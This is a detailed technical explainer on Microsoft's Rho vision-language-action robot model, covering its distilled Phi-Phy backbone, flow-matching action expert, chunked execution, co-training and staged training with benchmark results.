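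Training had three stages. The team first trained only the connecting network, on 2 million samples. It then trained the whole model on 62.8 million samples, each with a single image, and finally on 3.2 million more that covered long documents, groups of images and safety. This came to about 200 billion tokens and took four days on 240 Nvidia B200 chips. The developers say rival models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3 used more than one trillion tokens. The 200 billion figure covers only the multimodal training, since phi-4 had already been trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text.

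The team kept the Phi emphasis on chosen data, but most of the material now came from public datasets. Team members looked through each dataset by hand, usually for five to ten minutes. If the questions were good but many answers were wrong, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini write new answers. If the images were good but the questions were poor, they used the images to generate captions or simpler questions. They threw out datasets with badly flawed images. They also generated questions about what had changed across two or three successive screenshots, because they believed this would help a model follow events in real time, as computer-use programs and robots must.

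About a fifth of the training examples, mainly in mathematics and science, include written reasoning before the answer. The rest begin with a marker that signals a direct answer, and cover tasks such as captioning, reading text and locating objects. The model learned from this mix when to reason at length, but a user can override its choice. Forcing it to reason raised its score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, from 44.9 to 53.1, but lowered its score on AI2D, a test on science diagrams, from 84.8 to 79.7. The developers acknowledge that the model sometimes chooses the wrong mode.

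This ability to reason in writing has no direct use in Rho, which generates no text while it controls a robot.

The developers tested the model against other open models on ten benchmarks. Four of them show the general pattern.

| Test | What it asks for | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Phi-4-multimodal (2025) | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot v2 | Locating items on a screen | 88.2 | 28.5 | 91.5 |
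| ChartQA | Reading charts | 83.3 | 23.5 | 83.1 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 75.2 | 50.5 | 77.1 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 54.3 | 42.3 | 60.7 |

The new model was far better than Microsoft's earlier Phi-4-multimodal. But Qwen3-VL-8B, with about half as many parameters, beat it on eight of the ten tests when both had the same limit on answer length. Microsoft's main claim is that the model is more accurate than others of similar speed, and competitive with some that take ten times as much computing time and produce ten times as much output.

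Such scores are a poor guide to how well a model will control a robot. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the same minimal network to each of nine open VLMs to turn them into robot controllers, then tested them in three simulators. They found that general ability poorly predicted success. For example, Kosmos-2, an older model that is good at locating objects, beat the generally stronger Qwen2.5-VL in some of the simulated environments.

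### What Microsoft disclosed about the distillation

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The simplest method is to have the teacher answer many questions and train the student on the answers. Another method gives the student more information by training it on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

Suppose a model is asked what colour a button on the BusyBox is. An ordinary training example contains only the correct answer, "green". The teacher might give "green" a probability of 85%, "turquoise" 10% and "red" almost nothing. A student trained to match these numbers also learns that turquoise is a much smaller mistake than red, so it can get more from each example than from the correct answer alone.

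Bagaria and colleagues do not say whether they used either method. They write in their introduction that the backbone is "distilled from Microsoft's Phi-family VLM", and identify the 15-billion-parameter model as the teacher only when they discuss related work. They don't describe what the student learned to match, which weights it started from or how much computing power the distillation took. Another laboratory could therefore build a network of the same shape from their description, but could not repeat the distillation. They give no scores for Phi-Phy on tests like those in the table, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the teacher's ability it kept.

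The two models share developers. Neel Joshi, who led the work on Phi-Phy, wrote the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* with his colleagues Michael Harrison and Eduardo Salinas and three others. That team's 5-billion-parameter test version was close to Phi-Phy in size, and Phi-Phy may have been developed from it, although neither team has said so.

### From a camera picture to the decoder

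Phi-Phy has the same three-part design as its teacher: an image encoder, a projector (the connecting network) and a language decoder.

The encoder has 428 million parameters. It divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches, and produces a list of 1,152 numbers for each that describes the patch in the context of the rest of the picture. Phi-Phy uses the NaFlex variant, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues designed to preserve a picture's proportions and accept different numbers of patches (*SigLIP 2*, 2025). Phi-Phy can take between 256 and 3,600 patches per picture.

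Rho uses the minimum of 256 patches per picture. It resizes each camera picture to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels and fills any empty space with padding. This gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 768 patches for three cameras. A picture with a 4:3 aspect ratio, for example, fills only 12 of the 16 rows. The fixed number of patches keeps computing time predictable, but Rho loses the fine detail that helped the 5-billion-parameter test version find small items on a screen.

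Using 256 patches may be enough for many purposes. When Tschannen and colleagues varied the number of patches for one NaFlex encoder, scores on most tests rose steeply between 64 and 256 patches and more slowly up to 676. But a small connector could still be hard to see from across the table. The wrist cameras partly make up for this because they move close to whatever the gripper is about to touch.

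The two-layer projector then converts each patch's 1,152 numbers into a list of 3,072, the length that the decoder uses for words. The decoder learned to process lists that represent words, so the projector is also trained to produce lists that the decoder can process in the same way. The converted patches join the words of the instruction in one sequence.

That sequence passes through the decoder's 32 blocks. Each block first applies attention, which lets each position draw information from the positions before it. If the words "red wire" come after the picture, their numbers can take in information from the patches that show the wire. Attention has 32 parallel parts, called heads, which can pick up different relationships. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, expanding its 3,072 numbers to 8,192 and then reducing them back to 3,072. In a chatbot, the last block's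 output determines the next word, but Rho's action expert takes the sequence after block 14.

### Where the 4.68 billion parameters are

Bagaria and colleagues published Phi-Phy's total size, the size of its encoder and the main dimensions of its other parts, but not a full breakdown of its parameters. Readers can reconstruct one from the dimensions, because most of a network's parameters are in matrices, and the number in a matrix is its height times its width.

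Attention normally uses four matrices, each 3,072 by 3,072 here. Many recent language models have a gated feed-forward network, in which one matrix controls how much of another's output passes through. This type has three matrices, each 3,072 by 8,192 here. The decoder also needs a table of 3,072 numbers for each of the 100,352 tokens in its vocabulary, and a second table of the same size to convert its output back into tokens.

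| Part | Calculation | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in one block | 4 × 3,072² | 37.7 |
| Feed-forward network in one block | 3 × 3,072 × 8,192 | 75.5 |
| All 32 blocks | 32 × 113.2 | 3,624 |
| Two token tables | 2 × 100,352 × 3,072 | 617 |
| Image encoder | Published figure | 428 |
| Projector | 1,152 × 3,072 + 3,072² | 13 |
| **Total** | | **4,682** |

The result matches the published total of 4.68 billion. It depends on two assumptions that Bagaria and colleagues do not confirm: that the feed-forward networks are gated and that the second token table is separate from the first. Both are probably right, because feed-forward networks with only two matrices would reduce the total to about 3.9 billion, and a single shared token table would reduce it to about 4.4 billion.

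Almost all of the reduction from 15 billion parameters came from using a smaller language model. The teacher's language model has about 14 billion parameters, while Phi-Phy's decoder and token tables have 4.2 billion. Both models use a SigLIP 2 encoder, which is small in comparison.

Shrinking the language part looks like a sensible way to save parameters in a robot model. When Zhang and colleagues froze different parts of a VLM while training it for control, they found that the vision encoder had to keep learning for good results and that the language part mattered less. They concluded that vision was the main bottleneck. They did not test shrinking the language part, so their result supports Microsoft's choice only indirectly.

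### Pointing, counting and comparing pictures

Bagaria and colleagues added three new groups of data to train Phi-Phy on physical relationships, which had been largely missing from its teacher model's training. These groups supplied about 6 million of the roughly 100 million records in Phi-Phy's final training mix.

The first group contains public datasets made for robotics or for spatial questions, including RefSpatial and parts of RoboPoint. Typical tasks are pointing to an object that matches a description or finding an empty place to put something. For the second group, the team turned existing questions about single images into questions about several images, such as how many boats they show in total. The third group contains artificial charts and screens in which the model has to find a difference or pick the odd one out. The software that generates these images can also record the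 correct answer, so nobody has to label them.

Another 30 million records cover the more general skills of describing images, judging whether an object is present, and pointing to things, mostly on screens. Together, the two sets make up just over a third of the mix.

Such practice might help Rho follow an instruction like "Flip the top switch on". A model can correctly describe a picture as "a box with two switches" without representing exactly where either switch is. Answering a pointing question requires a location, so training on pointing should make the model represent locations more precisely. Counting requires it to treat neighbouring switches as separate objects, and questions about spatial relations give it practice in working out which one is on top. Comparing images is also useful because Rho receives up to three views of the same scene and has to match each switch across them.

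Much of the new data has little to do with physical tasks. Of the ten kinds of question that Bagaria and colleagues list in the second and third groups, seven are about charts or screens. Finding a changed bar in a chart may teach a model to compare images carefully, but not how a switch looks from the side. The team published no comparison between Phi-Phy and a version trained without the new data, so the data's contribution is unknown. They did keep some pointing and spatial questions during robot training, and tested the effect of that separately.

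The extra data seemed unlikely to crowd out other skills. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* describes an experiment that added 400,000 records about locating items on screens to the 5-billion-parameter test version's training mix of 1.6 million. The model's ScreenSpot v2 score rose from 48.2 to 60.0, while its MathVista score barely changed, from 37.4 to 37.3. The developers caution that they used too little data to reach the model's limits, and that conflicts between skills might appear in a larger mix.

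Research on other backbones suggests that the benefit for robots will be modest. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training in skills such as pointing and estimating depth. Getting better at these skills did not reliably improve robot control.

In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat more encouraging results for pointing. They trained separate versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model of about Phi-Phy's size, each on one kind of visual question, then turned each version into a robot controller and tested it in three simulators. With an action expert similar to π0's, extra training on pointing raised the success rate in all three, by 2.4, 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points. Training on spatial relations raised it by 0.6 points in one simulator and lowered it in the other two.

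Combining several kinds of question didn't add their benefits together. The best mixture paired pointing with questions about the robot's own situation, such as what its gripper was holding. In the two simulators where Lin and colleagues tested mixtures, this pair raised success by 4.0 and 1.8 points. A mixture of all seven kinds did worse than the pair in both, and in one it did worse than no extra training. Starting without a pretrained VLM lowered success by more than 20 points in every simulator. If Phi-Phy behaves similarly, Rho's performance depends much more on ordinary training on images and text than on the 6 million added records, and pointing is probably the most useful part of those records.

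Lin and colleagues also found that specialised training can damage a backbone. Training all the model's parameters on the new questions made it a worse starting point for robot control than training only a small set of added parameters. Bagaria and colleagues took a different precaution, mixing the new questions into Phi-Phy's general training instead of adding a separate stage at the end, so the model kept training on its other skills as it learned to point and count.

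## How the model turns images and words into arm movements

In Rho, Phi-Phy interprets the scene, and a second network, the 542-million-parameter action expert, produces the movements. It turns random numbers into a sequence of arm commands in ten steps. Rho-alpha, the January model, also had an action expert, which according to TechTalks combined images, text, touch and the position of the arms. Microsoft hasn't published that expert's dimensions, layer count or step count, so outsiders can trace the full path from camera to command only in Rho.

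### From the cameras to the action expert

Suppose a two-armed robot is told to "Pull out the red wire". Its control program sends Rho the instruction, up to three camera images and the current position of both arms. Rho uses only the latest images, so if a gripper hides the wire, the model has no record of where the wire was a second ago.

Phi-Phy processes the images and words together up to block 14 of its decoder, producing a list of 3,072 numbers for each image patch and each token. A learned conversion then shortens each list to 2,048 numbers, the width of the action expert. Rho does all this once per query and stores the result.

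The position of the arms skips Phi-Phy. A separate conversion turns it directly into one list of 2,048 numbers for the expert. The expert receives information about the scene only through the backbone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes this dependence on the backbone as a direct bottleneck in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the same reasoning applies to Rho. If the representation after block 14 doesn't distinguish the red wire from the blue one, the expert has no other source for that information.

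The expert processes a sequence containing the arms' position and one list of numbers for each command in the chunk. The expert has 12 blocks, each of which performs three operations. Self-attention lets the commands use information from one another, so each movement can fit the ones around it. Cross-attention lets every command use information from the stored images and words, such as the patches that show the red wire. The block ends with a feed-forward network, as in Phi-Phy.

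Every command has room for 32 numbers. In the format Bagaria and colleagues chose for training, a two-armed robot uses 20 of them. Each arm needs three numbers for the gripper's shift in position, six for its rotation and one for how far it opens. Three numbers can describe a rotation, but they can jump when the gripper barely turns, for example from 180 degrees to −180. The six numbers change smoothly, which makes them easier for the model to learn.

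Rho measures each shift and turn from the gripper's position at the start of the chunk. To move a gripper forward in four steps of one centimetre, it would predict 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres rather than 1 each time. If the second prediction is 2 millimetres too long, only the second position is wrong, whereas the error would carry into every later position if each command built on the one before.

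### Turning noise into a movement

A simpler network that predicts the commands directly can fail when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators go around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will steer between the two, into the obstacle. Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different routes.

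In training, the computer takes a recorded action chunk *a*, an equally large set of random numbers ε, and a time *t* between 0 and 1. It mixes them:

*x*ₜ = *t*ε + (1 − *t*)*a*

At *t* = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 0 it is the recorded movement. As *t* increases, the mixture changes at a constant rate of ε − *a*, its velocity. The expert receives the mixture, the time and the observation *o* (the images, the words and the position of the arms), and produces an estimate *v* of that velocity. Training reduces the average squared error:

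loss = mean of ‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *o*) − (ε − *a*)‖²

When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to mix in. Rho draws fresh random numbers at *t* = 1 and moves towards *t* = 0 in ten equal steps. At each step it subtracts a tenth of the estimated velocity:

*x*ₜ₋₀.₁ = *x*ₜ − 0.1 × *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *o*)

For example, one number in a chunk might have a correct value of 0.2 and a random starting value of 1.0. The velocity is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so each of the ten steps subtracts a tenth of that, or 0.08. The value goes from 1.00 to 0.92, then to 0.84, and reaches 0.20 after the tenth step. A chunk of 50 commands has 1,600 such numbers, including padding, and Rho changes them all together.

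If the expert could always estimate the velocity perfectly, one large step would work as well as ten. Small steps matter when there is more than one good movement. Suppose half the demonstrators used a value of 0.2 and half used −0.2. The random starting value of 1.0 doesn't indicate which to choose, so the best estimate uses their average, 0. The estimated velocity is then 1.0, and a single full step would end at 0, a movement nobody demonstrated.

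A step of 0.1 takes the value only to 0.9. From there, 0.2 is slightly more likely than −0.2 to be the right destination, and the difference grows as the noise shrinks. With ten steps, an ideally trained network would bring the value to about 0.20, or to about −0.20 if the value had started at −1.0.

The expert needs *t* because the same mixture can require different corrections at different stages. In every block, the time sets factors that scale and shift the numbers and control how much each operation changes them. Black and colleagues instead designed π0 to combine the time with the noisy commands only once, before the expert's first block. They also number time in the opposite direction, with noise at 0 and the finished movement at 1.

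Each of the ten steps needs a pass through the expert, which adds to the delay before the robot can move. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the commands the robot has just executed instead of from random noise, because those commands are usually closer to the next movement. Rho normally starts from noise, but it can also use a starting point learned from human corrections.

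The finished numbers still have to be converted to physical units. For pretraining, Bagaria and colleagues scaled each value so that the range from −1 to 1 covered the middle 98% of the recorded movements in a dataset. Rho reverses the scaling used for the robot it is controlling and removes the padding. The resulting values specify where each gripper should go, and the robot's control software calculates how to move the joints to get it there.

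### Executing part of each chunk

In the settings Bagaria and colleagues used for pretraining, Rho predicts 50 commands per query, and the robot executes 25 of them before sending the next query. Two of the robots in their experiments, the YAM Box and the FR3 Duo, take 30 commands per second, so each query provides about 0.83 seconds of motion (25 ÷ 30).

Only some of the 50 positions contain useful commands. The training chunks cover about one second, so at 30 commands per second only about 30 positions are real and the rest are padding. The UR AI Trainer, which takes 18 commands per second, gets only about 18 real commands from such a chunk and would have to send a new query sooner. Users can change how many commands Rho predicts and how many it executes without changing the network. For RoboEval, a simulated test of two-armed tasks, the team had Rho predict 32 commands and execute 16.

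Like π0 and SmolVLA, Rho cannot react to new images while the robot is executing commands based on old ones. If the wire slips out of the gripper 0.1 seconds into a 0.83-second run of commands, the arm keeps pulling for about another 0.7 seconds.

Querying more often shortens this blind period, but it can make the robot pause while it waits for the next chunk, and the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. One remedy is to average the commands where successive chunks overlap, but Black and colleagues found that this made π0 perform worse.

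Bagaria and colleagues note that Rho can work with real-time chunking, though they recommend no single remedy. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes this method, which computes the next chunk in the background while the robot executes the current one. It uses recent delays to predict how long the computation will take. If the predicted time is a tenth of a second, a robot that takes 30 commands per second will execute three more commands from the old chunk in the meantime. The method generates a new chunk that fits those three commands and continues from them, much as image software fills in the missing part of a photograph.

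*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* estimates that real-time chunking can cut π0's reaction time from one second to the 50 to 70 milliseconds needed to compute a chunk. That is probably too optimistic, because fitting the new chunk to the old one takes extra computation. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) warns that this added delay may hurt performance, and proposes training the model to handle delays instead. Bagaria and colleagues published no measurements of Rho with real-time chunking.

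### How large the action expert needs to be

To choose the expert's dimensions, Bagaria and colleagues trained several versions and compared them on RoboEval. Its eight tasks include lifting a pot by both handles, picking up a book lying flat on a table and passing a cube from one arm to the other. The team pretrained each version on 15% of the robot data, finetuned it on the eight tasks and tested it in three rounds of 100 attempts per task, for a total of 2,400 attempts.

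The researchers varied the width of the expert (how many numbers it uses for each command), the number of blocks, and the number and size of the attention heads.

| Width | Attention heads | Numbers per head | Blocks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 0.617 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 16 | 0.640 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 32 | 0.642 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 16 | 0.623 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 0.673 |

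Doubling the width helped only when each head still had 128 numbers. With 256 per head, the wide version did worse than the better narrow ones. Doubling the number of blocks in a narrow version made almost no difference.

The best version improved most on tasks that require precision or careful contact, such as stacking blocks and putting a book on a shelf. Bagaria and colleagues think that heads of 128 numbers can represent fine geometric detail, and that having 16 of them lets the expert track many relationships at once. They did not test this explanation directly.

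With 2,400 attempts, chance alone would typically move a success rate by about one percentage point, so the best version's 3.1-point lead over the next best is probably real. The three rounds appear to repeat only the test, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team retrained the same design.

That version had 1.649 billion parameters, more than a third as many as Phi-Phy. The team then removed about two thirds of them without a measurable loss:

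- Each block had its own network for turning the time *t* into scaling factors. Replacing these with one shared network and small adjustments for each block reduced the expert to 882 million parameters, and the success rate stayed at 0.673.
- In attention, each head normally has its own set of keys and values, which it uses to find and collect information. Letting four heads share each set reduced the expert to 693 million parameters, with a success rate of 0.672.
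- Removing four of the 16 blocks reduced it to the final 542 million, with a success rate of 0.671.

The first change saved by far the most parameters. Nearly half of the original model's parameters only adjusted the blocks to a single number, the time. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* credits an earlier robot model, FLOWER, with saving parameters in the same way.

Rho's expert is still larger than π0's, which has about 300 million parameters and a width of 1,024. *MambaAct* (2026) describes replacing π0.5's 311.5-million-parameter expert with a 29.7-million-parameter one built from a different type of network. Bagaria and colleagues tested only transformer experts with a width of at least 1,024, so their results don't rule out a much smaller expert of another kind.

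The team also ran some of the designs on LIBERO, a simulated test with 40 tasks. A version with a width of 1,024 succeeded 97.3% of the time, and one with a width of 2,048 succeeded 97.8%. Both scores are so close to the maximum that LIBERO was little help in telling good designs from better ones, so the team relied on RoboEval to choose among them.

### One backbone layer or all of them

Each of Phi-Phy's blocks produces a new version of the sequence of images and words, and the designer must choose which the action expert uses. In π0, the expert has as many layers as the backbone, and each uses the backbone layer at the same depth. In Rho, all 12 of the expert's blocks use the version from block 14. GR00T N1 also connects its action module to one middle layer. Using a single layer lets the designer choose the expert's depth independently of the backbone's, and the robot's computer has to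 store only one version of the sequence. Stopping at block 14 also saves computing time.

Bagaria and colleagues tested the alternative by connecting successive blocks of the expert to different layers of Phi-Phy. The success rate on RoboEval fell from 0.673 to 0.605, lower than any version in the table. This is strong evidence that a single connection works better in Rho, at least with the amount of pretraining they used. The test kept Rho's separate cross-attention, whereas π0 joins its two networks through shared self-attention, so the result doesn't show that π0's design is worse. The team published no comparison of block 14 with other single blocks, so a somewhat earlier or later one might work just as well.

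### Protecting the backbone's knowledge

Connecting a new action expert to a trained backbone can damage the backbone. The expert starts with random parameters, so its early estimates are poor. Training reduces the error using gradients, which show how each parameter should change. If these gradients pass from the expert into the backbone, training also changes parameters that store what the backbone learned from images and text.

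Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that this harmed π0's ability to follow instructions and slowed its training. In one example, π0 was supposed to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but it led to a 0% success rate in their tests because a VLM trained without robot data does not represent what a robot needs.

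Knowledge insulation stops the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone during training. The backbone instead learns about movement by predicting the recorded movements as tokens, much as RT-2 did, and it continues to train on ordinary images and text. The expert learns to produce continuous commands from the backbone's representation, and after training only the expert generates movements.

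Rho lets gradients from its expert reach the backbone instead of blocking them with knowledge insulation. The team limited the damage to the backbone by giving it a learning rate 100 times lower than the expert's during pretraining and by mixing in questions about images.

Bagaria and colleagues attribute this choice mainly to the amount of data. They note that Driess and colleagues demonstrated the benefit on a dataset that probably contained more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings. MolmoAct2's developers, who had less data, found little difference between a layer-by-layer connection with insulation and a single connection without it. The Rho team had a dataset closer in size to MolmoAct2's and had found no advantage in connecting several layers in its own test, so it chose the simpler design.

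This is a reasonable argument for the single connection but a weaker one for leaving out insulation. The MolmoAct2 comparison changed both at once, so a benefit from one could have hidden harm from the other. Michael Murray, who led the design of Rho's architecture and training, implemented knowledge insulation and ran experiments on the features he built, according to the list of contributions. The team published no results for insulation.

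RoboEval would also be a poor test of the damage that Driess and colleagues describe. Its eight tasks involve different objects, so a model could often work out what to do from the images even if it had become worse at understanding instructions. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically tested how well Rho follows varied instructions or copes with changes in wording.

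## How the model was trained, stage by stage

Microsoft trained Rho in two stages, and users carry out a third. Microsoft first pretrained the model on recordings from many robots, which produced Rho-base. In the second stage, midtraining, it trained Rho-base into three versions, Rho-YAM-Box, Rho-UR-AI-Trainer and Rho-FR3-Duo, each on many tasks with a single robot. A user then finetunes one of these versions on demonstrations of a particular task. Bagaria and colleagues added the middle stage because a model finetuned straight after pretraining has to learn the robot and the task from the same few demonstrations.

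### Pretraining on many robots

The pretraining mixture is 90% demonstrations from more than a dozen kinds of robot and 10% questions about images. All the demonstrations use two arms, except for a small selection from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection pooled from many laboratories.

Some of the demonstrations were recorded without a robot, using a method called UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface). A person performs the task with hand-held grippers while a camera records, and software works out how the grippers moved. The Rho team used the same grippers that the YAM robot carries. Xiaomi (2026) used this method on a far larger scale than the Rho team, pretraining Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of such recordings before adding any robot data.

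Even skilled operators make mistakes in long tasks, so the team cut the faulty stretches out of its recordings of the YAM Box, UR AI Trainer and FR3 Duo. The developers of π0.5 kept mistakes in the pretraining data and removed them later, while those of its successor, π0.7, kept them but labelled them as errors. A model that trains on mistakes may learn to recover from them, so Rho may have had cleaner examples but fewer chances to learn recovery.

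The team converted every recording to the gripper-based format described in the previous section. In this format, "three centimetres forward" describes the same movement on any arm, even though each robot needs different joint angles to make it. π0 instead uses each robot's own commands, mostly joint angles, and GR00T N1 has a separate conversion network for each robot.

As part of the conversion, the team scaled the commands at each position in the chunk separately, because every movement is measured from the start of the chunk. A gripper might be one centimetre from its starting point after the first command and 20 centimetres away after the thirtieth, so a single scale would squeeze the early commands into a narrow range near zero.

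Pretraining ran on 48 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, peaked at 0.0001 for the action expert and 0.000001 for the backbone. In a test of four learning rates for the expert, 0.0001 led to a success rate of 0.673 on RoboEval after finetuning. Halving the learning rate led to 0.641 and doubling it led to 0.633, so this setting mattered about as much as the expert's width. The team published no similar test for the backbone's learning rate.

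### Keeping the backbone's knowledge

The questions about images are meant to keep the backbone from losing what it had already learned. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), from the Toyota Research Institute and Tsinghua University, report such a loss in robot models they built on Google's PaliGemma 2. After training on robot data alone, the backbone could no longer produce any language and did badly on nearly all standard tests of image understanding. When the team mixed in ordinary questions about images, the backbone did better on most of those tests than it had before robot training.

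Developers call this mixing co-training. In Rho's version, each update uses either a batch of robot examples or a batch of questions. Robot batches train the backbone and the action expert together, while question batches train only the backbone, which has to predict the words of the answer or the location of something in the picture. The questions come from RoboPoint and RefSpatial, which Microsoft had already used to prepare Phi-Phy.

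Two settings control how much the questions affect the backbone. The first is the probability of picking a question batch for an update, which is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a robot batch. The second is a weight of 0.02, by which the computer multiplies the error on question batches before working out how to change the parameters. Raising the share of question updates would leave fewer updates for robot data. Raising the weight would not reduce the number of robot updates, but the questions might then undo some of what the backbone was learning about movement.

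The 10% is a share of updates. Each question batch has 384 examples and each robot batch has 3,072, so questions make up only about 1.4% of the examples the model processes.

Midtraining keeps both settings, but finetuning drops the questions. In Bagaria and colleagues' finetuning recipe, the backbone's learning rate also rises to match the action expert's, 100 times what it was in pretraining. The protection therefore ends at the stage that users carry out themselves. This could matter for a robot that has to understand varied requests, though it may not for one that does a single job in response to one instruction.

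### Simulated data and OmniReset

In January, Microsoft said that simulation "plays a key role" in making up for the shortage of robot data. Kolobov told TechTalks that the simulated data was meant to give Rho-alpha "a rough prior idea" of what touch and force readings look like and how they can help. The simulation did not have to match reality closely for this purpose.

For Rho, the team generated movements in Nvidia's simulator, Isaac Sim, with a method similar to OmniReset. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniReset as a way to teach a simulated robot difficult tasks without human demonstrations. Several members of the Rho team, including Bagaria and Kolobov, co-wrote the paper.

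OmniReset uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they work and adjusts itself to earn more. The first reward is hard to get. A robot that starts learning to put a peg in a hole by moving at random will almost never pick up the peg, let alone insert it, so it has hardly any successes to learn from. Engineers usually help with demonstrations or a hand-designed series of easier exercises, which they have to prepare again for each task.

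Yin and colleagues instead changed where the attempts begin. A simulator can put objects anywhere, so each attempt starts in one of four kinds of situation:

- The peg is on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the workspace.
- The peg is on the table and the gripper is right next to it.
- The gripper is holding the peg in the air.
- The peg is in or near the hole and the gripper is touching it.

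When the peg starts partly inserted, a small push may complete the task, so the program soon earns a reward. It can then learn that holding the peg above the table is useful because it can lead to a partly inserted peg, and keep working backward until it can do the whole task, without anyone programming the order. A user specifies only the object, the goal and the workspace, and software generates the starting situations. For example, it finds partly inserted positions by placing the peg in the hole and knocking it loose with small random forces.

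The resulting programs rely on the exact position of every object, information a physical robot does not have. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated attempts and used them to train a second program that works from camera images. They tested it on a one-armed robot without further training.

| Task | Exact positions, simulated | Camera images, simulated | Camera images, physical robot |
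|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% |

A program trained on 100 physical demonstrations succeeded only about 2% of the time on each task, though 100 demonstrations are very few compared with 80,000 simulated attempts. The drawer results suggest that success in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot. Rho depends less on direct transfer because its developers used simulated movements only to supplement physical demonstrations.

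Those examples cover five tasks on the UR AI Trainer: stacking cubes, and placing and inserting objects with each arm separately. The team varied the objects' colours and the cameras' positions and focal lengths so that the model would not depend on one appearance. Four of the five tasks are described as using one arm, which fits Yin and colleagues' remark that it is not yet known whether OmniReset will work for two-armed tasks.

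Simulation played only a small part in training the September model. Bagaria and colleagues describe the simulated movements in the pretraining mixture as "a smaller set", all for the UR AI Trainer. That robot's midtraining combined about 36 hours of simulated movements with roughly 260 hours of physical demonstrations. The other two robots' midtraining demonstrations were all physical, so simulation supplied about 4% of the midtraining hours overall.

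Microsoft gave no such figures for Rho-alpha, so the share may have fallen since January or always been small. One of the original reasons for using simulation no longer applied, because Rho does not take touch readings. The team also published no comparison with a version of Rho trained without simulated data, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much those 36 hours helped.

### What pretraining contributed

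To test the rest of the pretraining recipe, Bagaria and colleagues pretrained one version on robot data and questions and another on robot data alone. Each made one pass through about 15% of the robot data. A third version skipped this stage and started finetuning with Phi-Phy and an untrained action expert. The team then finetuned all three the same way on two simulated tests.

| Pretraining | LIBERO, 20,000 steps | RoboEval, 20,000 steps | RoboEval, 40,000 steps |
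|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data and questions | 0.963 | 0.623 | 0.673 |
| Robot data only | 0.943 | 0.558 | 0.652 |
| None | 0.924 | 0.542 | 0.610 |

The full recipe did best throughout. On RoboEval, the questions seem mainly to have made finetuning faster. They added 6.5 percentage points after 20,000 steps but only 2.1 after 40,000, and chance might explain much of that smaller gain. The benefit of robot data alone grew over the same period, from 1.6 points to 4.2.

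On LIBERO, the questions helped most on tasks with several stages or varied goals and least on picking out the right object, where the version without them already succeeded 98% of the time.

More pretraining data probably helps further. The finished Rho-base, pretrained on the complete mixture, reached 0.734 on RoboEval after 40,000 steps of finetuning, up from 0.671 for the same design after the short pretraining run. The first 15% of the data raised success by about as much as the rest did, so returns were diminishing.

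### Midtraining on one robot

In midtraining, the model practises many tasks on the robot it will control, without enough time on any one of them to master it.

| Robot | Hours of physical demonstrations | Task families | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAM Box | About 290 | 65 | Winding cables, folding clothes, putting earbuds in their case |
| UR AI Trainer | About 260 | 28 | Packing tools, routing cables, wrapping objects |
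| FR3 Duo | About 280 | 19 | Folding towels, pouring, plugging in computer cables |

The UR AI Trainer demonstrations average about nine hours per task family. Bagaria and colleagues say this is generally too little for 90% success on long, precise tasks, but enough to give the model broad knowledge of how the robot moves. About half of the YAM Box recordings come from laboratories and half from everyday surroundings.

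To measure what this stage adds, the team used *RoboTwin 2.0* (Tianxing Chen, Zanxin Chen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated benchmark that has 50 two-armed tasks and generates demonstrations automatically. The Rho team chose a robot with two UR5e arms and midtrained Rho-base on about 23,000 demonstrations of 45 tasks. They held out the other five: hanging up a mug, moving a stapler, serving a burger and fries, handing over a microphone and stacking bowls.

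The researchers then finetuned both the midtrained model and plain Rho-base on the five held-out tasks, using 12.5%, 25%, 50% or all of the 2,750 demonstrations. Until performance levelled off, the midtrained model needed about half as many demonstrations as Rho-base to do equally well. For example, it matched Rho-base's 50% result with 25% of the demonstrations. Its success rate was 30% higher than Rho-base's when both used 12.5%, and the advantage shrank with more data. The midtrained model also did better in a harder version of the test, with clutter on the table and changes in lighting, background and table height.

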